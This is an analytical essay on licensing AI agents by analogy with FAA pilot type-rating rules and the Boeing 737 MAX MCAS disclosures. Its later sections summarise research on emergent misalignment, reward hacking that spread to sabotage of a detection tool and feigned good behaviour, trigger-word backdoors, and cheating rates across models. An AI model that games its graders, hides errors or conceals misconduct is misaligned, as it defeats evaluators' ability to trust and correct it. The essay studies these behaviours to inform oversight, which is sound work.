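On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

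Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to the FAA by name and described it as new. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but that Boeing had delivered the information in fragments to disconnected groups, so its significance was hard to see. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions.

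Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the company left MCAS out of the training material to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful. But the record of the 2013 meeting lists cost and training as reasons. Boeing also had evidence that pilots might struggle, which it did not share with the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in error, and judged the result "catastrophic".

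Three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing still argued that the MCAS difference did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". Under the current circular, the FAA assigns no training level to a difference that affects none of these. This exemption keeps trivial differences out of the table, but it also lets an applicant shorten the table by arguing that a difference doesn't matter.

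### What the training caused and what the design caused

The design of MCAS started both emergencies. It relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and stop it. Better training would not have prevented a bad sensor from triggering MCAS.

Training affected the crews' chances of recovery. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the motor that was moving the stabilizer, and they landed safely. A crew could therefore survive the failure if someone recognised it in time. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that pilots should have been able to practise MCAS failures in a simulator.

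Written information alone did not prevent the second accident. Within two weeks of the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about false sensor readings, and Boeing had sent them a description of MCAS. These documents were roughly equivalent to Level A training, though Boeing's test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to handle the problem.

A simulator course might not have helped either if Boeing had kept MCAS off the list of differences. The FAA's doubts in 2015 concerned other systems, so a course designed to address them could have covered those systems thoroughly without mentioning MCAS. The omission was probably a more serious mistake than the choice of Level B, because it also deprived the FAA of a reason to choose a higher level.

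The effects of training and design can't be separated completely, because Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training influenced the design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing rejected a backup airspeed calculation partly because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing reversed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. When the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required both redesigned software and simulator training.

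### Who writes the list

Credit should rest on a complete and accurate list of the differences between the two aircraft, but the manufacturer applying for credit has a financial interest in keeping that list short. FAA staff noted in 2015 that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training because of the cost to their customers. Those customers have little reason to object, since a shorter course saves them money. Passengers, who bear much of the risk, have no part in the negotiation.

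Boeing's managers argued that making the two models alike was a safety measure, because a pilot might fly both on the same day. Lyall and Wickens's findings partly support this argument. But it is a reason to build aircraft with fewer differences, not to leave out a difference that remains.

Congress changed the law in December 2020. In its current circular, the FAA asks makers of large airliners to disclose any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and to justify their assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond to failures. FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the boards must now also use airline pilots with varying levels of experience.

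These changes would have made MCAS much harder to overlook, but the applicant still drafts the table and helps plan the tests. Applicants can also influence independent testing. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that during the MAX's recertification, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### What a difference table for AI would contain

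Suppose a company has a grant that lets an AI agent issue refunds, and wants credit towards a grant that lets it cancel subscriptions. Both jobs involve reading a customer's message, checking an account and applying a policy. A useful table would mainly list the differences between the two jobs.

| Difference | Refunds | Cancellations | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes in | Account holders | Sometimes relatives of a customer who has died | New test cases |
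| "Close" command | Closes the support ticket | Closes the account | Supervised trial on live requests |
| Usual amounts | $5 to $50 | Contracts worth hundreds of dollars | Cases with implausible figures |
| Undoing a mistake | Company corrects the payment | Deleted files may be lost | Tests of when the agent escalates |
| Layout of the reply | Company logo at the top | Logo at the bottom | None |

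The "close" command has the features that cause negative transfer in pilots, namely a familiar action in familiar surroundings with a different result. We would need to measure whether AI systems make the same sort of mistake. The table should include the usual amounts because of the Melbourne accident. An agent might follow every step of the cancellation procedure correctly and still miss that a figure is ten times too large.

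The table would also need a separate version for each direction of transfer. An agent that handles cancellations well might need little further testing before it issues refunds, but it could be unsafe to let an agent that handles refunds well start processing cancellations with so little testing.

A table comparing two versions of a model is harder to write than one comparing two aircraft. Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS and could have listed it. An AI developer can likewise list its deliberate changes, such as new training data, instructions or tools, but retraining can also change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. The table would therefore need a second part, recording differences an evaluator found by running both versions on the same cases. Those cases should include faults, such as a customer database that returns the wrong record. MCAS became dangerous when a sensor failed,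 so a comparison of two aircraft without faults could easily have missed the danger.

The developer should also have to list anything that acts without a request from the user or the model, such as a filter that rewrites answers, software that retries a failed payment, or a router that sends some requests to a cheaper model. Engineers may consider these minor, much as Boeing treated MCAS as part of speed trim. The comparison should go back to the last version given the full test, since many small updates can add up to a large change.

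A regulator could reduce the developer's influence by deciding which kinds of difference matter, as California did with the seven changes that require an amended permit for a self-driving car. It could also withdraw all credit if a developer knowingly left out a relevant difference. This would make deliberate omissions risky, but it would not reveal differences the developer had not noticed. The evaluator would need its own test cases and access to both versions to find those.

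## Whether an AI's skill at one task predicts its skill at another

A difference table shows an evaluator what to test. A company might argue that its agent should skip most of those tests because it already handles refunds, invoices and complaints well, and so will very likely handle cancellations well too. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, but the same model can still be excellent at one task and poor at another.

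### Scores that rise together

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If AI skills were separate, a model's rank on a law benchmark would be a poor guide to its rank in mathematics. Ilić and Gignac tested for this separation with factor analysis, a technique that finds a few hidden quantities that could account for scores on many tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation between models, compared with the 40% to 50% that general intelligence typically accounts for in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the difference is partly due to people getting tired and losing concentration during long tests. They also concede that their tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test does.

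Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found much the same in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Three components explained about 97% of the variation in scores on seven benchmarks, and the first was close to an average of all the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that they then used the components to predict performance on complex tasks outside those benchmarks. These predictions were more accurate than ones based on a model's size and the computing power used to train it. A regulator could use this kind of transfer to predict results on one task from results on others.

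Those models are now old, but the pattern has lasted. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The choice of benchmarks seems to matter little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between Epoch's index and a measure built from different benchmarks.

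Scores on individual benchmarks correlate less closely than these indices do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. The figure was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Epoch warns that a wide spread of release dates raises these figures, because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost anything. Models considered for a licence would mostly be recent, so the correlation among them is probably lower. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge, though some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

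### Uneven results from one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model scored 79% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's.

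Fable 5.2 falls further short of people at freelance work than at puzzles. The two scores can be compared because people have completed both kinds of task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported that people could solve all of the test's environments, and human professionals had completed the freelance projects for pay. Without those human results, the difference in scores could mean only that one test is harder. The scoring rules differ too much to measure the gap exactly.

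Progress from one model to the next is also uneven. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored roughly double the 21% that Anthropic reports for its earlier Claude Opus 5.5. It gained very little on some other benchmarks, and Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 still leads on a couple where a judge rates the finished work. He also still prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. A company that replaced Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 for every task would make some of its work slightly worse.

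The gaps in AI skill are also getting harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer through simple errors or made-up facts. This makes grants of autonomy harder to draft, because a regulator can exclude arithmetic more easily than lapses of judgement halfway through a long project.

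METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has used time horizons to compare models' abilities across different kinds of task. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine existing benchmarks. The best models at the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions, but their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that could do programming that takes an expert an hour and a half might therefore fail at a minute or two of clicking through menus. On one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined.

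Current models far exceed those absolute figures. METR found that computer use was roughly two years behind the stronger domains but improving about as fast, so a gap of this kind may close. But new gaps may replace it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated during 2026, METR still expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

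Performance can differ just as sharply among tasks of similar length within one domain. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was about 50%, but its results were almost perfectly predictable on about two-thirds of the tasks. This partly helps licensing, because an evaluator who tests the right task will find the failure quickly, but she can't find it by testing a similar task that looks equally hard.

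The usual signs of a task's difficulty don't help much in predicting an AI's success either. METR found no significant relation between what freelance programming jobs paid and how well OpenAI's o1 model did on them. It also found that models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones.

### What a correlation leaves open

These two sets of findings are compatible, because a correlation across models describes how models compare with each other. Suppose three models succeed on 70%, 80% and 90% of refunds, and on 50%, 60% and 70% of cancellations. The correlation is perfect, so a company can find the best of the three for cancellations by picking the one that is best at refunds, but that model will still fail on 30% of cancellations.

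Refund scores help predict cancellation scores once someone has tested other models on both tasks. If the first two models each did 20 points worse on cancellations, 70% is a sensible forecast for the third. But the forecast would be imprecise. If we treat Epoch's 0.73 as an ordinary correlation, knowing one score removes only about a third of the uncertainty about the other. If cancellation scores had a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, they would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points among models with the same refund score. Such a forecast can rule out a clearly unfit system, but it is useless for deciding whether a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases.

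Human scores on different tests are also correlated, but no aviation regulator licenses pilots because they did well on an intelligence test. The FAA gives pilots credit for one aircraft toward another only after comparing the two aircraft.

How far AI skills generalise to new tasks also depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, developers improve a model at every task by improving one underlying ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

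Epoch finds a little evidence for the contingent world. After removing the general component, which captures about half the variation in its data, it found a weaker second component that it considers only borderline significant. Models that score high on this component tend to be strong at agentic tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect.

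Some newer evidence from robotics suggests that skill at one task does carry over to others. Fable 5.2 beat most specialised robot-control systems on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, and it has improved even at robot tasks that Anthropic never explicitly trained it to do. Skills probably carry over in part, some more than others. Where a skill depends on training for the specific task, a good record on ten tasks mostly shows that the developer trained for those ten. A regulator deciding whether that record should earn credit towards an eleventh task should therefore ask whether the developer trained for that one too.

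### What people infer from an AI's successes

The person who gives an AI system new duties is often a manager who has seen it do something else well. Several experiments have tested how well people infer an AI's skill at one task from its skill at another, and the results are discouraging.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports the best-known experiment on this question, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants got GPT-4, others got GPT-4 and a short course on using it, and the rest worked without AI. About half of the consultants worked on developing and launching a new shoe, through 18 tasks that the researchers had checked were within GPT-4's abilities. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced noticeably better answers.

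The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential. The researchers designed the case so that the spreadsheet seemed sufficient but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and also took the course. Yet the AI users' recommendations were rated more coherent. Many consultants didn't notice that the task was beyond what the tool could do, even though they were experts working on familiar material.

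A current model might well solve the case. The researchers designed the task to defeat GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary work contains such traps. It does count against the common fallback of letting an AI try a new task as long as a person checks the result. The checker may do worse with the AI than without it, and a wrong answer is harder to catch when it is well written.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

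They also show that a more capable model can do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users who try the first will give it only arithmetic, but those who try the second will reasonably assume that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong. The second model therefore makes more mistakes, even though it is at least as good on every question. Similarly, Meta's Llama-2 correctly tracked football players who had swapped positions, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording.

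Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by training a small program to predict people's judgements and using it in place of users. GPT-4 best matched the expectations of users willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong, but it came last for users who wanted to be 99% sure. The order of the models in the second comparison means little, because the scores ran only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The more useful finding is that all eight models scored so low when mistakes had serious consequences.

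Newer experiments suggest that people form one overall impression of an AI and are slow to revise it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. People who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, people changed their ratings only about half as much as the evidence justified. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

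Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since AI abilities are correlated to some extent, and a person who started from nothing each time would be ignoring information. But people have no way of telling how much to carry over.

People may also give too little weight to an AI's failures on easy tasks, which should worry them most. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. The failures were all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. If the tool had kept the same success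 rates on the new diagrams, its expected value would have fallen from 45 cents to 25. Bids did not differ significantly by whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams. A careful manager would treat failures on easy cases as a warning, because a tool that fails on them is harder to predict.

### How many cases a record is worth

A regulator could replace these impressions with a calculation. Suppose an agent's success rates are known in several related domains, such as refunds, invoices and address changes. Before it tries cancellations, the best guess is that its success rate there will be similar. A beta distribution expresses that guess as *a* imaginary past successes and *b* imaginary past failures. The more imaginary cases there are, the less each real case changes the estimate.

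If *m* is the average success rate across the domains and *s* is the standard deviation between them, the properties of the beta distribution give

*m* = *a* / (*a* + *b*) and *s*² = *m*(1−*m*) / (*a* + *b* + 1).

Rearranging the second equation gives the number of imaginary cases:

*a* + *b* = *m*(1−*m*) / *s*² − 1.

If an agent's success rate averages 95% across domains, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the credit is 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² − 1 = 18 cases. Processing a million refunds would not raise it, because those cases measure the agent's skill at refunds very precisely but not how much its skill varies between domains. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the credit is 474 cases.

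The table shows what happens when the agent then tries 50 real cancellations. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements.

| Standard deviation between domains | Credit, in cases | Estimated success rate after 40 successes in 50 | After 50 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 81% | 99.7% |
| 5 points | 18 | 84% | 98.7% |
| 2 points | 118 | 91% | 96.5% |
| 1 point | 474 | 94% | 95.5% |

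In the bottom row, ten failures in 50 hardly change the estimate. That is correct if success rates differ by only about a point between domains, but dangerous otherwise. The last column is less intuitive because the agent with the most credit has the lowest estimate after a perfect run. This happens because credit is evidence that the new success rate is close to the old ones, which averaged 95%. So a long record at 95% can't help an agent qualify for a task that requires 99.9%.

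A better record can reduce the number of test cases needed. If the earlier domains average 99.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the credit is 998 cases. That would cut the number of failure-free cases needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from roughly 3,000 to about 2,000. With a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the credit would be only nine cases.

To get that saving, the regulator first has to know that the standard deviation is as small as 0.1 points. With 1,000 graded cases in a domain, luck alone moves the measured success rate by about that much, so each earlier domain would need many thousands of graded cases before real differences between domains could be distinguished from luck. A busy refund system might build up such a record in ordinary work, if somebody reliably checks the results. A new product would lack that record and have to take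 the full test in each domain.

The number of domains an agent has worked in also matters. If it has worked in only five, and its success rates across them have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7 points. The credit could then be anywhere from 13 to 330 cases, and a cautious regulator would allow 13.

The formula also assumes that the new domain is similar to the old ones. A developer could make the spread look small by submitting five types of refund, much as Boeing kept its list of differences short. Cancellations may contain a trap that refunds don't, such as a "close" command with a different effect, and refund data won't reveal it. The regulator should choose the domains and include some where it expects the agent to struggle.

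Even then, the beta distribution may have the wrong shape. With an average of 95% and a standard deviation of 1 point, a domain with 80% success is practically impossible. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) instead describes performance as having pockets of high competence and holes of high error. If one domain in 30 is a hole, a developer that has tested ten will probably not have found one, and its agent will look much more consistent than it is. Some direct testing is therefore necessary in each new domain before the agent works there unsupervised, however much credit it gets for its results in other domains.

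Those direct tests also need varied cases. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

Finally, the calculation gives every failure the same weight. A regulator could run it separately for serious errors, but these are rarer, so the regulator would need a much longer record to learn how they vary between domains. The calculation also covers only errors of competence, so an agent that issues every refund correctly but hides a mistake from its supervisor would have a perfect score.

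## Whether misconduct in one task counts against an AI in others

An agent that hides its mistakes in one job may do so in every other job. Aviation law treats dishonesty differently from a lack of skill. The FAA tests skill one type of aircraft at a time, but its rules on health, sobriety and honesty apply to a pilot whatever she flies. A captain who fails the test for a Boeing 777 can keep flying her 737, but if she forges a logbook entry, she can lose every certificate she has.

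### Rules that cover every aircraft

The medical certificate a pilot needs depends on the kind of flying, not the type of aircraft. Under the current eCFR, an airline captain needs a first-class certificate, a commercial pilot usually needs at least a second-class one, and a private pilot can generally fly with a third-class one. Most glider and balloon pilots don't need a medical certificate.

The eCFR's *Eligibility requirements* for the airline transport certificate, the highest pilot certificate, include being "of good moral character", a phrase the rule does not define. Private and commercial applicants face no such requirement. Under FAA guidance quoted in the podcast episode *Good Moral Character*, inspectors are to ask each airline transport applicant about felony convictions and look into any that she reports.

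Under § 61.15, a pilot can lose the right to fly because of what she does on the ground. A drug conviction is grounds for suspending or revoking any certificate or rating, even if no aircraft was involved. So is a second drink-driving case within three years of the first. The pilot must report each drink-driving case to the FAA within 60 days. Failing to report even the first is grounds for revocation, so a pilot with one drink-driving conviction risks more under this rule by hiding it than by reporting it.

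In November 2025, the FAA replaced § 61.59, which dealt with forged records, and similar rules in 14 other parts of the aviation code with a single set in part 3. The eCFR's *General Requirements* now forbid anyone to make an intentionally false statement, or knowingly leave out a material fact, in a document that the FAA receives or that shows compliance with its rules. A violation is a basis for revoking anything the FAA has issued to that person. AOPA's *Falsification rulemaking*, written by a lawyer at the pilots' association, gives the example of a woman who lies on her medical application and loses both her own certificate and her flight school's.

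Reigel (2021), an aviation lawyer, writes that the FAA regards anyone who intentionally falsifies a record as unqualified to hold any certificate, and usually revokes all of that person's certificates by emergency order. A pilot whose certificate was revoked ordinarily had to wait a year before applying for another, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Offenses involving alcohol or drugs* (2012).

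Honest mistakes have narrower consequences. The FAA first proposed that they, too, could put any certificate at risk. Airlines, pilots and manufacturers objected that this would punish people for mistakes and discourage them from reporting safety problems. In response, the FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) limited the risk to the certificate that the incorrect statement helped to obtain. To prove intentional falsification, the FAA must show that the pilot knowingly made a false statement about a material fact.

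The all-or-nothing penalty makes sense for pilots because the system depends on records that nobody checks at the time. An examiner who sees 1,500 hours in a logbook can't go back and observe those flights. A pilot who invents some of the hours undermines the evidence for all her ratings. She also shows that she will break a rule when it is inconvenient, though the same inference might not hold for an AI.

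### How bad conduct spread from code to other subjects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025, later published in *Nature*) tested whether training a model to do harm in one narrow task would change how it behaved elsewhere. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The retrained model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a bored user.

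The controls are more informative than the headline rate. Training on secure code had no such effect, so further training on code was not the cause. In another control, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it to use in a security class, and that model did not become hostile either. The hostility spread to other tasks only when the training examples showed the assistant deceiving the user. The FAA makes a similar distinction between false statements and knowingly false ones.

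Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with less exotic training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and up to 40% of the answers on other subjects were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a very small model, with half a billion parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced much of the effect to a few internal features, one of which is active on text by morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed the effect.

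Developers don't train billing agents on deliberately harmful examples, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise by accident. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) came closer to ordinary practice. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks and reinforces whatever earns a high score. A model can sometimes score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can end a test program early so that the program reports success.

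Anthropic's researchers first gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training that they knew to be vulnerable. As the model learned to cheat, its scores on unrelated tests of misconduct got worse. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear better behaved than it was. Models that the researchers kept from hacking did not get worse in this way.

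The researchers then told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting. It still hacked in nearly every case, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. As with the security class, what the model learned seems to have depended on whether the behaviour counted as breaking a rule.

The result deserves somewhat less weight because the researchers taught the model the tricks and picked tasks where they would work, and a developer trying to prevent cheating would do neither. But developers sometimes leave loopholes in training tasks without knowing it, and the study gives a plausible account of what could follow.

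### Why varied training might favour cheating

A training score can reinforce behaviour that it doesn't measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to predict which traits will become more common. If *z* is how strongly an answer shows some trait and *w* is how heavily training favours that answer, the average of *z* changes by

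Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The first term is selection, where a trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers that score well. The second term covers changes in the trait within an answer from one round to the next.

Suppose half of a model's answers use a shortcut, and 60% of those pass the test, compared with 40% of the others. If training reinforces only passing answers and the second term is zero, the shortcut's share rises by 0.05/0.5, or 10 percentage points, to 60%. Behavior that tends to accompany the shortcut, such as concealing it, would also become more common.

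The researchers checked the equation on a model learning school mathematics, scored only on whether its answers were right. They measured features at the model's twelfth layer and trained only the later layers, which kept the second term at zero. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active over 20 rounds, while those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened within five rounds, though the model's mathematics continued to improve. The features did not represent misconduct, so this result supports only the mechanism.

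Varied training can also favour strategies that work across many tasks. If a developer runs 10,000 practice attempts in a single environment, a trick that works only there could be reinforced 10,000 times. If the developer spreads those attempts evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced at most 100 times, while a strategy that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader wants, could still be reinforced 10,000 times. Van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for such pressures in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which predicts that more varied training favours general strategies if total computing stays the same. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, even a general strategy that is very rare at the outset can dominate if training is varied enough.

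If this is right, general-purpose models are more exposed than narrow ones, because developers train them on so many kinds of task. The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, that did not replicate the result. Both findings could be correct, because the two models had different training, so a regulator would have to test each model instead of assuming that all of them seek reward.

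### Cheating rates between models and within one

Models differ in how much they cheat. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Fewest scenarios that could produce this rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 13 |
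| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that Gray Swan ran each of the 25 scenarios equally often. Under that assumption, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would have an overall rate of 4%. Fable 5.2's 4.1% could therefore come almost entirely from one scenario, or the model could cheat about one time in 25 in every scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios.

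The rates could vary more between scenarios within one model than between models, but an average can't show whether they do. A regulator would need to see the rate for each scenario to choose a remedy. If Fable 5.2 cheats in one recognisable situation, a grant can exclude that situation, but if it cheats at a low rate everywhere, narrowing the grant won't help much and someone has to check its work.

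The two Google models' cheating rates differ by nearly 55 points, so a developer's good reputation is weak evidence about any one of its models. The rates also don't predict how often the same models would cheat in ordinary office work, which may offer fewer chances to cheat.

### When misconduct depends on the setting

Some of the experiments that showed misconduct spreading also showed that it can stay hidden. Betley and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger word. Without the trigger, the model almost never gave a misaligned answer, even to questions it often answered that way with the trigger, so an evaluator who didn't know the word would have passed it.

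Anthropic found a less contrived example when it gave its cheating model ordinary safety training, most of which resembled chat. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent on code. A regulator who relied on the chat tests to grant it autonomy in coding would have been misled.

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests a vocabulary that fits both findings. He borrows a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside a model that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. On this view, asking whether a model is honest may be like asking whether someone who is always on time for work and always late for dinner is punctual. It is more useful to know which contexts activate the pattern and whether the next task contains any of them.

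High stakes are one condition that low-risk work can't reproduce. An agent handling $50 refunds has little to gain by deceiving anyone. In October 2026, METR reviewed a claim about much higher stakes, Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic's models had by then done a vast amount of everyday work, but that record had not settled the question. METR's reason also holds only while models lack the capability to do such harm, and a more capable model could behave just as well in everyday work while being more dangerous.

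### What one violation should cost

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is a cheat, meaning that it will deceive people when it benefits from doing so. Refunds offer few such opportunities, so a cheat would deliberately break the rules in only one refund in 100,000, and a sound agent in one in ten million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how differently the regulator should weigh clean refunds and violations.

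| What the regulator learns | Chance that the agent is a cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| 1,000 refunds with no violation | 9.9% |
| One violation, certainly deliberate | 92% |
| One apparent violation, if reviewers mistake an honest error for deceit once in 10,000 cases | 11% |

A thousand clean refunds barely change the estimate of whether the agent is dishonest, because a dishonest agent would probably have a clean record over that many too, but one proven violation changes it enormously. On these assumptions, a million clean refunds would almost rule out dishonesty. If a dishonest agent would never deceive anyone over a refund, however, clean refunds would not be evidence of honesty, no matter how many there were.

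The last row strongly supports the FAA's distinction between error and falsification. If reviewers can't tell the two apart, an apparent violation is barely more worrying than no violation. The regulator therefore needs to establish intent, or whatever corresponds to it in software. Reviewers could rerun the case many times to see whether the agent conceals the error only when concealment helps its score, or only when it appears to be unobserved. An agent that misreports a refund at random is probably just unreliable. This evidence is harder to get than a pilot's forged logbook, and sometimes it will be inconclusive.

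Even a proven violation does not show how far the misconduct extends. The FAA can revoke all of a pilot's certificates and ratings because this affects only one pilot, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model. The fault may also lie in one company's instructions. For instance, an agent told to close every complaint within five minutes might start recording unresolved complaints as resolved. Running the same model with other instructions and tools would help show whether the fault lies in the model or in how the company set it up. If the misconduct stops, the problem is mainly in that deployed system, but if it persists, every grant of autonomy that relies on the model should be reviewed.

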